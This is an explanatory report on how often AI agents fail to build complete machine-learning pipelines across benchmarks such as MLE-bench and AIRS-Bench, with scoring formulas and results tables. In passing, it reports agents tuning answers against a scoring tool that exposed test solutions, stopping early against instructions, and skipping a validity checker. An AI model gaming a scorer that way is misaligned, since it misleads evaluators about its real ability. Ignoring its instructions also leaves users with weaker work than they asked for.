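# Why AI agents fail to build complete machine-learning pipelines: failure rates and common bugs

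## What it takes to build a machine-learning pipeline, and how agents are tested on it

A machine-learning pipeline is all the code that turns raw data into predictions that can be graded. It loads the data, sets part of it aside for checking, converts the data into numbers the model can use, defines and trains the model, measures its performance, applies it to new examples and writes the predictions to a file. Engineers have long written these pipelines by hand, and researchers now test whether language models can write them unaided.

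In these tests, the language model works as an agent, repeatedly writing code, executing it, reading the output and deciding what to do next. A run is one complete attempt at one task, within a limit on time or steps. A run produces a valid result if a grading program can read and score its output, however poor the score. The failure rate is the share of runs that produce nothing to grade, and it includes runs in which nearly all of the code was sound.

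### One pipeline, stage by stage

TinyImageNet is a standard collection of small colour photographs in 200 classes. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one of seven test tasks, with 100,000 images for training and 10,000 for scoring. Agents in that test submit a saved model, but elsewhere they more commonly submit a file of predictions. Suppose an agent must submit predictions for the 10,000 scoring images without access to their labels.

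The loading code reads the training images into one array of shape (100000, 64, 64, 3), which holds 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A separate list holds the 100,000 labels. These are often text, such as "goldfish", but the model needs numbers, so the code assigns each class name an integer from 0 to 199. The program must keep this mapping so that it can turn the numbers back into names at the end.

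The program next sets aside some of the labelled images, say 10,000, as a validation set that the model never trains on. With 500 images per class, taking the same number from each class leaves 450 per class for training and 50 for validation. In both sets, the images and their labels stay in matching order.

Preprocessing then rescales the colour values, usually by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. PyTorch, a common library for this work, puts the colour channel before the rows and columns, so each picture changes shape from (64, 64, 3) to (3, 64, 64). Preprocessing also alters the training images at random, which makes them harder for the model to memorise. Kampa and colleagues' starter program pads each picture by 8 pixels and crops it at random, flips some pictures left to right and varies the colours. It groups the images into batches of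 256, so the model receives an array of shape (256, 3, 64, 64) and 256 integer labels.

The model in that starter program is a small convolutional network, a type of model that slides learned filters across a picture. Its four stages shrink the picture while raising the number of channels from 64 to 512. The network then averages each channel over what remains of the picture, which leaves 512 numbers per image, and a last layer converts these into 200 scores, one per class. The output for a batch therefore has shape (256, 200). A loss function compares the scores with the true labels and returns a single number, lower being better. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for one image is

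loss = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k) )

where z_k is the score for class k and y is the code of the true class. The program averages this over the batch. A model that gives every class the same score has a loss of log 200, about 5.3. An untrained network should start somewhere near that figure, and a first printout far away from it is a cheap warning that something is wrong.

Training repeats one small step many times. For each batch, the program computes how changing each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass over 90,000 images in batches of 256 takes 352 steps. This stage outputs a set of trained weights.

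For validation, the program applies those weights to the 10,000 images it held out, without the random alterations, and predicts the highest-scoring class for each. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and random guessing would give 0.5%. Validation accuracy is used to choose between versions of the program and doesn't count toward the official grade.

To make predictions, the program rescales the unlabelled test images in the same way, keeps them in their original order, and runs them through the model, which produces an array of shape (10000, 200). The program reduces this array to 10,000 class codes and looks up the class names. Finally, it writes a CSV file (a plain-text table) with a header line and 10,000 rows. The task specifies the columns, which might be the image's file name and the predicted class.

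None of these stages is hard on its own, and textbook code exists for all of them. But adjacent stages must handle the shape, order or encoding of the data consistently, and Python enforces only some of these requirements. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, adds a second stream of data and so more requirements to meet.

### The loop and the scaffold

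A language model by itself only produces text. Other software, called the scaffold, has to run the code, return the output and choose which program to work on next. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers, defines an agent as the combination of a model and a scaffold. This definition is sensible because a test score always measures the two together.

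One agent scaffold works in a loop that starts with a draft prompt containing the task description. The model replies with a plan of three to five sentences and one complete Python program, which is kept simple at this stage. The scaffold runs the program and returns its printed output, and the model judges from that output whether there was a bug. If there was, a debug prompt gives the model the faulty code, the error output and any earlier repair attempts. If the program worked, an improve prompt tells the model to make one specific change, so that the next run measures the effect of that change alone. The programs form a tree, with each repair or improvement branching off the version it came from, and a search rule picks the branch to extend.

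Other scaffolds follow one sequence of steps. In the ReAct style, which Lupidi and colleagues also test, the model writes some reasoning and a single command, reads the result, and writes the next command. The agent has no search tree to fall back on, though it can still undo its own edits.

Scaffold designers put a lot of effort into the last stage of the pipeline, producing a submission file. The draft prompt in AIRS-Bench mentions submission.csv repeatedly, once in capitals with five exclamation marks. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) modified a scaffold called AIDE for *MLE-bench*, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, so that it marks a program as buggy if it leaves no submission file. This check catches programs that train an excellent model, print a good validation score and exit without an error, but never write the file.

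Every run also has a time limit. In AIRS-Bench it is 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and the tree-building scaffold stops any single program after four hours, so an agent using that scaffold can't train a model that needs six. The agent has to estimate how long its programs will take before it has run any, and leave enough time to make predictions and write them to the file.

A missing library or a clash between software versions can stop a correct program, so some failures are not the agent's fault. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) runs every attempt in an isolated container, with the software for each task already installed, to keep such faults from being counted as agent failures.

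### Grading against hidden answers

The grader is usually a short program that applies its checks literally. One AIRS-Bench task, for example, uses school-level arithmetic word problems, with 300 in the test set. The agent gets the text of the problems and must produce a file with one column, headed "Answer", and 300 rows. It also gets the grading script, but not the copy of the test data that contains the answers, so it cannot calculate its own test score and has to rely on validation. The script checks that the file has the right number of rows, compares the predictions with the answers row by row and prints the share that match.

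This script shows the two kinds of bug that matter for the rest of this report. If the agent's program loses one problem and writes 299 rows, the script stops with an error and gives no score. This is a fatal bug, a fault that leaves the run with no valid result. If the program writes all 300 answers but shuffled the problems before predicting, the row count is correct, so the script compares each answer with the wrong problem and prints a low accuracy. This is a silent bug, which raises no error and leaves a result that is valid but wrong, or worse than it should be. The task description tells the agent to preserve the row order, but no code checks it.

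The same shuffle in the TinyImageNet example would reduce accuracy to about 0.5%, the same as guessing, no matter how good the model was. The validation score would still look normal because the mistake happens after validation. A silent bug that lowers accuracy by only three points is even harder to notice, since the result looks exactly like that of a slightly weaker model.

Evaluations differ in how much feedback agents get before the final grade and in how they are graded. Chan and colleagues provide a checker that agents can use as often as they like. It reports whether a file is valid, with an error message if not, but never gives a score. They grade only a file at one prescribed location, and they forbid agents to fill in predictions by hand instead of training a model. Garikaparthi and colleagues go further and let the agent call the grader during the run. Kampa and colleagues load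 the agent's saved model and generate the predictions themselves, which removes the CSV file as a source of error but requires the model to load correctly in their code. They score four of their seven tasks, including TinyImageNet, on the validation data. This is an easier test than hidden answers would be, because an agent can choose between its models using the same data that decides its grade.

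### Degrees of "from scratch"

The amount of the pipeline that the agent has to write varies greatly, and the phrase "from scratch" obscures some of this variation because it is used in two senses. Chan and colleagues use it for tasks that come without a starter solution. Kampa and colleagues use it for training without pretrained weights (those of a model already trained on other data), so their comparison of benchmarks lists MLE-bench as *not* from scratch. The absence of working starter code is the relevant sense for a study of failures, because the agent cannot introduce a bug into a stage that it never touches.

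The tests that give an agent the least to start with provide data and a description but no code. The agent has to write every stage of the pipeline, from loading the data to producing the output file.

Other tests give the agent an empty function with a fixed interface. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a task generator, DiscoGen, and a fixed selection of its tasks, DiscoBench. It divides image classification into four modules that an agent may have to write: the loss, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), the network and the preprocessing. A blank loss module specifies its inputs and the single number it must return, but contains no logic. DiscoBench blanks either one module or all of them and keeps the surrounding code fixed. It grades the agent's modules by using them to train models on datasets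 the agent has never seen, so a module that works only for 200 classes or 64-pixel images may break.

With a working baseline, the agent receives a program that already trains a model and tries to beat it. Running that program unchanged should give the grader something to score. A full repository contains more code. For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues took the code of five conference papers from 2025 and removed the method that each paper had proposed, but kept the datasets, evaluation scripts and competing methods. The agent has to devise its own method and fit it into other people's code.

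| Evaluation | What the agent starts with | What it hands in | Budget for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues | Empty folder: data and a description, with pretrained models allowed | Usually a CSV file of predictions | 24 hours, one H200 GPU |
| MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues | Empty folder: data and a competition description | A CSV file of predictions | 24 hours, one A10 GPU |
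| DiscoBench, Goldie and colleagues | Empty functions inside working code | The completed modules | A fixed number of actions |
| 1GC-7RC, Kampa and colleagues | A working baseline, with data loading and evaluation locked | A saved model | 40 to 120 minutes, one A100 GPU |
| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | A full repository without the paper's own method | Code and results in the repository | 12 to 24 hours, one GPU, about $10 to $20 in model fees |

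The scale orders tasks by how much code the agent receives, not by difficulty. Inventing a method that beats a published one is harder, even with starting code, than training an ordinary image classifier without any.

Some researchers disagree about how much code agents should be given at the start of a test. Lupidi and colleagues withhold starter code so as not to steer the agent towards a known solution. Goldie and colleagues object to starting with either no code or a complete implementation. They argue that writing a whole codebase mostly measures software engineering, while a complete implementation encourages agents to adjust its settings without changing the underlying ideas. This seems right to me for tests of research ability. But whether agents can build complete pipelines is a question about software engineering, so starting from an empty folder is the most direct test of it.

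## Failure rate and the quality of successful attempts are different measurements

An agent that starts from an empty folder may hand in nothing that the grader can read, or it may hand in a working but mediocre model. A single average score mixes these two outcomes. To separate them, let p be the share of runs with a valid result, which makes the failure rate 1 − p. Let q be the mean score of the valid runs alone, or quality given success. Let s0 be the score that a benchmark gives to a run with no valid result. The mean over all runs is then

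overall score = p·q + (1 − p)·s0

Many benchmarks set s0 to zero, which leaves p·q. The meaning of that zero varies by benchmark. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) reports that AIRS-Bench assigns 0 to the minimum baseline and 1 to the best published result. An agent that crashes on AIRS-Bench therefore scores the same as one that trains a model no better than the baseline.

### Two agents, three rankings

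Suppose two agents attempt the same task ten times each, and failures score zero. Agent A produces nine valid runs that average 0.50, and Agent B produces five that average 0.80.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid runs, p | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean score of valid runs, q | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Expected score of one run | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Expected best of three runs | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Chance that at least one of three runs is valid | 99.9% | 87.5% |
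| Chance that all three runs are valid | 72.9% | 12.5% |

B trains better models, but A is the better choice for someone who will run an agent only once. B becomes the better choice if the user can make three attempts, or even two, and keep the best. All three attempts fail with probability (1 − p)³, so if every valid run scores q, the expected best of three is q·(1 − (1 − p)³).

This result depends on several assumptions, and changing most of them can change the winner. One is that a failed run is worth zero. If it is worth s0 instead, A scores 0.45 + 0.1·s0 and B scores 0.40 + 0.5·s0, so B leads on a single run when s0 exceeds 0.125. A user who can fall back on an older program worth 0.20 therefore does better with B. If a failure does harm, such as causing a missed deadline, s0 is negative and A's lead grows.

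Another assumption is that an agent's valid runs all score the same. If half of A's valid runs score 0.10 and half score 0.90, q is still 0.50, but the expected best of three rises to about 0.77 and A overtakes B. Real agents can be this uneven. *AIRA_2* (2026) lists the best and mean scores for each AIRS-Bench task, scaled so that 100 is the best published result. On code retrieval, one baseline agent's best run scored 63.0 and its mean was 23.2. *When Agents Fail* (2026) sensibly reports both the best and the mean of the same four runs, since either figure alone could mislead.

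To keep the best run, the user also has to recognise it without seeing the hidden answers. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) splits an agent's success into the chance that a correct answer appears during the run and the chance that the agent then submits it. Similarly, three runs help only if one of them produces a good pipeline and the user picks it. The user can easily rule out a run with a missing file, but has to trust the validation scores to rank the rest. Three runs also cost three times as much as one.

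The formula also treats the runs as independent. If B always fails on the same half of a benchmark's tasks, repeating the runs doesn't help and B stays at 0.40. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how much outcomes vary when the same task is repeated. They run each task five times, calculate the share of successes, p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0.

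Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on web research and customer service benchmarks and found low consistency in all of them. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Neither benchmark involves building pipelines, but if pipeline failures are similarly erratic, retries should help. The same inconsistency is a problem when an agent runs unattended. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Agent A is in that position because it completes three jobs in a row only 73% of the time.

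### What happens when failed runs are dropped

Reporting q alone can mislead because failed runs are not a random sample. Some comparisons do this on the reasoning that a crash provides no information about the quality of an agent's models. For example, two agents might produce equally good models when they finish, scoring 0.90 on each of ten easy tasks and 0.30 on each of ten hard ones. If one finishes every task and the other crashes on all the hard ones, their q values are 0.60 and 0.90, so the agent that failed more scores 50% higher. This selection effect can also lower q if an agent crashes mainly when it tries ambitious models, because dropping the failures removes attempts that might have scored well.

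The way a benchmark scores failed runs can change how agents compare. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had four agents, all using the same language model, build prediction models for 15 medical tasks, three times each. Three of the agents delivered a valid file in all 45 runs, while the fourth, AI Scientist v2, failed in 12. Its mean score is 0.355 when those failures count as zero, far below AIDE's 0.474, but rises to 0.467, almost level with AIDE, when they are left out.

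Multiplying AI Scientist v2's valid share, 0.733, by 0.467 gives 0.342 rather than the overall score of 0.355. The formula is exact when all runs are pooled, but Zhou and colleagues average within each task first, and the failures are spread unevenly over the tasks. A gap between the two numbers is a quick sign of this unevenness.

### A higher gold-medal rate and a lower average

The ranking of real agents can also reverse between the two measurements, as it does for A and B. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a program will print, including error messages and the validation score. An agent can then draft several programs and execute only one. *MLE-World* compares plain AIDE, which executes every program it writes, with five policies that use the predictions. One policy, Fusion, drafts four programs, reads their predicted output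 and merges them into a new program to run. Another, UCB, picks the program with the best predicted score after adding a bonus for predictions that the model is unsure about.

Each agent made 51 eight-hour runs, three on each of 17 Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench's Lite subset. The main score is the percentile, which is the share of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats. A failed run scores zero.

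| Eight-hour runs | Plain AIDE | Fusion | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 78.4% | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Mean percentile, valid runs only | 47.0 | 49.1 | 51.1 |
| Mean percentile, all runs | 36.9 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
| Gold medals | 11.8% | 5.9% | 9.8% |

Plain AIDE won gold twice as often as Fusion, but it failed more often and its mean percentile was about ten points lower. Failures account for most of that gap. With the same q of 47.0 but Fusion's share of valid runs, plain AIDE's mean percentile would have been more than eight points higher.

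The gold rates depend on very few runs, six against three. One task, detecting insults in online comments, accounted for 17 of the 31 golds won by plain AIDE and the five ungated prediction policies. Its leaderboard has only 50 teams, and a top-five place earns gold. Twelve of the 17 tasks produced no golds, so the gold rate does not capture differences in performance on them. Fusion's valid submissions that did not win gold averaged the 46th percentile, compared with about the 38th for plain AIDE.

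In a later set of 12-hour runs, the two agents' ranking on q reversed. Fusion produced a valid result every time and averaged 47.5. Plain AIDE produced one in 84.3% of its runs and averaged 45.4 overall, which works out to about 54 for its valid runs. Plain AIDE was therefore clearly ahead on q but slightly behind across all runs, by a margin small enough to be chance.

A high q is suspect when the agent fails more often, because the failures may have kept low scores out of its average. In the eight-hour runs, UCB scored two points higher than Fusion on valid runs. But UCB's six failures were all on three tasks (cleaning scanned documents, identifying birds and flagging toxic comments) where no policy averaged above the 37th percentile. Fusion finished five of those six runs, so its average includes their low scores. On the 44 runs that both agents completed, their means were 52.1 and 52.2,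 and UCB's lead disappears. Comparing only shared runs removes much of the bias, but it also discards the hard tasks on which reliability matters most.

Ko and colleagues left out five of the subset's 22 tasks because their agents rarely made progress on them, so valid rates on all 22 would probably be lower.

These percentages also count runs rather than individual programs. Plain AIDE executed about 145 programs in each eight-hour run, and 84% of them crashed. A run still counts as valid if one program produces an acceptable file, so the run-level failure rate can be 22% even when most programs crash.

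Responsibility for a failure isn't always clear either. In one of UCB's failed runs, the only program that finished without an exception had no accepted validation score, and the submission checker also returned a server error. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing scientific papers, records infrastructure failures separately from an agent's failure to produce something executable. It also averages every agent's score over the same 93 tasks, so an agent can't raise its mean by skipping some. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research and development, is stricter and counts as failures two runs that a model's provider refused. That is reasonable for measuring what a user will receive, but it makes it harder to draw conclusions about the agent's code.

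### How little a few runs show

An agent that succeeds three times in three attempts looks dependable, but three runs are weak evidence. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of three successes is (1 − f)³. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

So an agent could succeed in all three runs and still have a failure rate of almost two in three. Replacing the 3 with n gives the bound for n clean runs, which is 45% after five and 26% after ten. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 consecutive successes. For the three agents that completed all 45 of their runs in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the upper bound on the average failure rate is about 6.4% on that mix of tasks. For any single task, with three runs each, the bound is still 63%.

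The comparison of A and B was just as uncertain. Two equally reliable agents would still produce a split at least as uneven as nine and five valid runs out of ten about one time in seven. The example treated 0.9 and 0.5 as true rates, but ten runs per agent are too few to establish them.

Failures also reduce the evidence about quality, because q is calculated only from valid runs. Ten attempts by B yield five scores. When success is rare enough, there are too few scores to compare agents. Goldie and colleagues found it difficult to rank agents for this reason on the version of DiscoBench in which the agent writes every module.

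### Repeating the same setup thousands of times

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied run-to-run variation on a much larger scale. Their agents have a narrower job than building a pipeline. Each task comes with a published specialist model, already installed with its trained weights, and the agent must find it, prepare the data and run it correctly. In one task the agent estimates the redshifts of galaxies, which indicate their distances, from 20 images. In another it predicts how 300 RNA sequences fold, and in a third it answers 152 astronomy questions. Only the fourth task, recognising the DNA regions called promoters, requires the agent to train the model further. The completion rates therefore don't measure how often agents fail to build whole pipelines, but the study shows what affects p and q separately.

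The researchers varied five settings:

- how much information the agent receives about the specialist model, in four levels from nothing to a full recipe;
- whether the agent writes out its reasoning and keeps it, in three levels;
- how firmly the prompt asks it to check its answer, in four levels;
- the time limit, which is 5, 10 or 20 minutes;
- the language model, a small, medium or large version of Qwen3.5.

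The study used a full factorial design, which tests every combination of settings. Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs, but it can't show that more time helps one model and hurts another. Each of the 432 configurations was run five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs.

| Task | Runs that finished in time | Configurations that finished in some runs but not others | Finished runs that failed to clearly beat a trivial score |
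|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy redshifts | 76.3% | 40.3% | 53.8% |
| Astronomy questions | 95.3% | 18.1% | 4.7% |
| DNA promoters | 89.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| RNA folding | 61.7% | 72.0% | 8.7% |

Across the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some runs and ran out of time in others, with nothing changed between runs. Someone who tried one of these configurations only once could have concluded either that it worked or that it didn't.

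The last column of the table shows that a finished run can still produce a poor result. On the galaxy task, the score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average redshift every time. Wiedmann and colleagues set a low bar, an R² above 0.25, but more than half of the finished runs missed it. Multiplying the completion rate by the share of finished runs that cleared the bar shows that only about 35% of all attempts did clearly better than predicting the average. Missing knowledge explains most of this. Agents with no information about the specialist model missed the bar in about 90% of their finished runs, while agents with the full recipe, including the exact image preprocessing, never missed it.

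Among finished runs that did beat the trivial score, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variation in scores on the three tasks where the specialist model beats the language model. The other 54% came from rerunning the same configuration. Treating 0.46 as the reliability r of a single run, the reliability of a mean over n runs is

r_n = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

which reaches about 0.81 at n = 5. This is the basis for their advice to run each configuration about five times. Five is closer to a minimum, since the figure rises to about six when all finished runs count and to eight for the galaxy task alone.

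Increasing the time from 5 to 20 minutes raised the completion rate, p, for all three models but lowered q for the two weaker ones. The share of the gap that the agent closed between the language model's own score and the specialist model's fell by 0.067 for the small model and 0.030 for the medium one, but rose by 0.025 for the large one. Perhaps a weak agent uses the extra minutes to pursue a bad approach until it has something to submit. But the selection effect could produce the same pattern, because poor runs that used to time out now finish and lower the average.

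The researchers checked this using only configurations that finished at least once under every time limit, and the small model's loss shrank to 0.045. When they required at least three finished runs under each limit, the loss disappeared. That stricter test keeps only the more dependable configurations, so extra time could still do real harm in the others. Still, the evidence that extra time makes a weak agent's work worse is not as strong as the headline averages suggest.

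Asking agents to check their work had little effect. The firmest instruction, not to submit unless the agent's own verification was convincing, raised the share of runs that compared answers with some reference from 19% to only 22%. About three quarters of runs checked only the format. Two models then received a tool that scored the current answer on request. The share of runs that made a real comparison roughly tripled, and scores rose on every task. For the medium Qwen model, the share of the gap closed rose from 0.82 to 0.92, but runs took longer and cost more.

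The tool scored answers against the test's own solutions, which most evaluations do not allow. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged 4.4% of these runs as likely attempts to tune answers against the tool, and excluding them barely changed the averages. The gain is still best read as an upper limit on what an ordinary checker, such as a validation script, could achieve.

On the astronomy questions, the language model alone answers 97% correctly and the specialist model only 67%, so the agent should have ignored the specialist. Instead, it used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69% correct. Nearly all of these runs finished and beat random guessing, so they would count as successes under both p and the trivial-score test.

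### Pass/fail or graded scores

Scoring each run as pass or fail discards information that a benchmark keeps if it gives credit in proportion to quality. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored existing runs from several benchmarks in both ways. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, the official graded score separates the ten best models into three statistically distinct groups, but all ten tie under a pass mark set at the level of the median human. They also reran some tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. On one task, all runs by three models passed, although one model's programs were typically 10.9 times faster than the starting point and the other two models' programs were typically only 1.3 times faster.

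Raising the pass mark doesn't solve this. With the mark at the contest winner's level, 89% of the earlier models on ALE-Bench score zero on every task. Dong and colleagues propose a graded score with a separate validity check:

s = G · min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

G is 1 if the result passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. J is the measured quantity, such as speed. J_base is a baseline, and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. If the expert made a program 4 times faster, a speed-up of 2 scores 0.5 and a speed-up of 16 scores 2. The cap of 3 keeps one extreme result from dominating the average. For measures with no natural zero, such as most Kaggle metrics, the formula is linear.

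Pass/fail scoring is better when a result is useful only if it meets every requirement. In FrontierCS 2, a run passes only if it meets the threshold on every metric. Most runs with a higher final score than the human reference still miss at least one threshold, so the mean score would overstate their success. Partial credit for completed steps can do the same. *ARE-bench* (2026) reports both the share of checklist items that an agent satisfies and the share of tasks on which it satisfies all of them. A pipeline that never writes its predictions could still satisfy most of the items and leave the user with nothing. Partial credit therefore obscures the failure rate, which grading the quality of finished results need not do.

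Studies of pipeline building disagree about whether medals are a good measure. Ko and colleagues prefer percentiles to medals on MLE-bench tasks because medals are all or nothing. Dong and colleagues found that medals separated the top MLE-bench agents into four groups, while their graded score separated them into only three because extreme values of some Kaggle metrics blurred the average. The results can be reconciled, because medals work tolerably well with many tasks but badly with few. Dong and colleagues had 74 tasks, whereas Ko and colleagues had 17, one of which supplied most of the golds. Percentiles also limit the influence of extreme values, whereas Dong and colleagues graded on the raw metrics.

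The height of the pass mark also changes what a pass rate measures. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports the share of tasks with a valid submission, then the shares above the human median and at bronze, silver and gold level. Only the first of these measures p alone. The gold rate depends on both p and how often valid submissions score that highly, so a low gold rate could come from constant crashes or from reliable but ordinary models. Dong and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting both the share of runs that pass the validity check and the mean graded score, with failures counted as zero. When every task has the same number of runs, dividing the mean score by the share of valid runs gives q.

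## How often agents fail, and what debugging and retries change

In 2024, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested on MLE-bench failed to deliver a valid file in 17% of its runs, and most of the others failed in about half of theirs. By November 2026, several agents had delivered a valid file for all 75 MLE-bench competitions. But on AIRS-Bench, published in February 2026, the average agent failed in 45% of its runs.

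### MLE-bench in 2024

Chan and colleagues ran four language models in AIDE, the tree-building scaffold, for up to 24 hours per competition. They also ran GPT-4o, one of the four, in two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB. They counted how many runs produced a submission file and, separately, how many produced one that passed the grader's checks.

| Model and scaffold | Left a file | Valid file | Any medal |
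|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 70.7% | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 68.9% | 51.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 46.3% | 27.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 59.1% | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 65.6% | 44.3% | 0.8% |

o1-preview nearly always left a file, but the grader rejected about one in six of them. Rejected files account for roughly nine-tenths of its failures. Many of these failures looked avoidable, because the agents had a validity checker. The transcripts show that they didn't always use it, even though their prompts encouraged them to.

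GPT-4o produced valid files at a similar rate in all three scaffolds, but about 16% of them won a medal with AIDE, compared with 8% with OpenHands and 2% with MLAB. One likely reason is that AIDE keeps asking the model for improvements until the 24 hours are up or it has produced 500 programs, while OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving the score for the full day.

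The agents also planned poorly around their time and hardware limits. Some ran commands that overloaded the memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run. They rarely mentioned how long their code would take. Adding GPUs made little difference to GPT-4o with AIDE, which won medals in 9.1% of runs without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read from the two-GPU runs. Extending the time limit from 24 to 100 hours raised the medal rate to 11.8%.

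### The same competitions two years later

*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collects the published results of later agents on all 75 competitions and adds its own. The table below shows some of these results and the 2024 result for o1-preview. The last column is the medal rate divided by the valid rate.

| Agent | Language model | Hardware and time | Valid | Any medal | Medals per valid file |
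|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | A10, 24 h | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20% |
| ML-Master (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | A100, 12 h | 93.3% | 29.3% | 31% |
| R&D-Agent (2025) | GPT-5 | V100, 12 h | 53.3% | 35.1% | 66% |
| InternAgent (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | A800, 12 h | 96.4% | 36.4% | 38% |
| Famou-Agent (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A800, 24 h | 96.9% | 43.6% | 45% |
| ML-Master 2.0 (2026) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Two 4090s, 24 h | 95.6% | 56.4% | 59% |
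| MARS (2026) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | A100, 24 h | 98.7% | 56.0% | 57% |
| AIBuildAI (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | A100, 24 h | 100% | 63.1% | 63% |
| MLEvolve (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | H200, 12 h | 100% | 65.3% | 65% |
| Pro² Agent (2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | A100, 24 h | 100% | 70.7% | 71% |
| Pro² Agent (2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | A100, 48 h | 100% | 76.0% | 76% |

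Most of the rise in medals came from better predictions in the files that agents delivered, and only a small part came from fewer failures. If o1-preview had delivered a valid file every time, and the same share of valid files had won medals, its medal rate would have risen from 16.9% to 20.4%, still 50 percentage points below Pro² Agent's 24-hour result. Even 20.4% is probably too high, since the failed runs were likely on harder competitions.

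R&D-Agent is an exception to the trend. It failed in almost half of its runs, yet two-thirds of its valid files won medals, about twice the share for ML-Master. If it failed mainly on hard competitions, its high share is partly a selection effect. InternAgent, which used an older model but failed far less often, had a higher overall medal rate.

These comparisons are loose because the agents differ in language model, hardware and time limit as well as in design. Chen and colleagues also ran each competition only once per time limit. Seventy-five successes in a row put the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate at 3.9%, so the agent is reliable on this mix of tasks but may still fail sometimes. Its two medal rates differ by only four competitions, 57 against 53.

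The competitions are all public, so familiarity with them could also inflate the newer results. To test this, Chan and colleagues rewrote the competition descriptions to hide their origin. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. That result can't rule out memorisation in models trained after the benchmark came out.

Pro² Agent has several features that address the failures of 2024. It tests a new pipeline on a few small batches before the full run, to check memory use and whether the loss behaves normally. A monitoring program stops training when the loss becomes infinite or data loading stalls, and it can give a nearly finished run more time. The agent also keeps a record of past errors, their causes and the fixes that worked, which it checks before changing the code. Chen and colleagues didn't separately test how these features affect the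 valid rate, so it is only a plausible guess that the features improved it.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports 100% valid submissions and medals on 82% of tasks with Gemini-3-Flash on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 least complex competitions in MLE-bench. Switching to GPT-5.5 raised the medal rate to 86%. Plain AIDE was less dependable in 2026 runs by Ko and colleagues, failing in about 16% to 22% of them with a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B.

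### AIRS-Bench

Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 agents on AIRS-Bench, which also supplies no starter code. Each agent combined one of six language models with one of three scaffolds and got at least ten 24-hour runs per task. The simplest scaffold lets the model draft one program and never repair it. The second, ReAct, has the model work step by step. The third is a tree search, taken from AIRA-dojo, that always extends the program with the best validation score.

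To put different tasks on one scale, Lupidi and colleagues first convert each raw score s into

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

where s_opt is a perfect score. The normalised score is then

(φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_sota) − φ(s_min))

where s_min is the worst observed score and s_sota the best published one. Suppose the worst agent gets 40% of answers wrong and the best published method gets 10% wrong. An agent that gets 20% wrong scores 0.5, because it has halved the error once and the published method has halved it twice. Failed runs score 0.

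| Language model | Valid, one draft | Valid, tree search | Valid, ReAct | Score, one draft | Score, tree search | Score, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.0% | – | 0.161 | 0.402 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0% | 84.0% | – | 0.077 | 0.400 | – |
| o3-mini | 64.0% | 85.6% | – | 0.171 | 0.391 | – |
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 78.1% | 79.5% | 0.057 | 0.309 | 0.178 |
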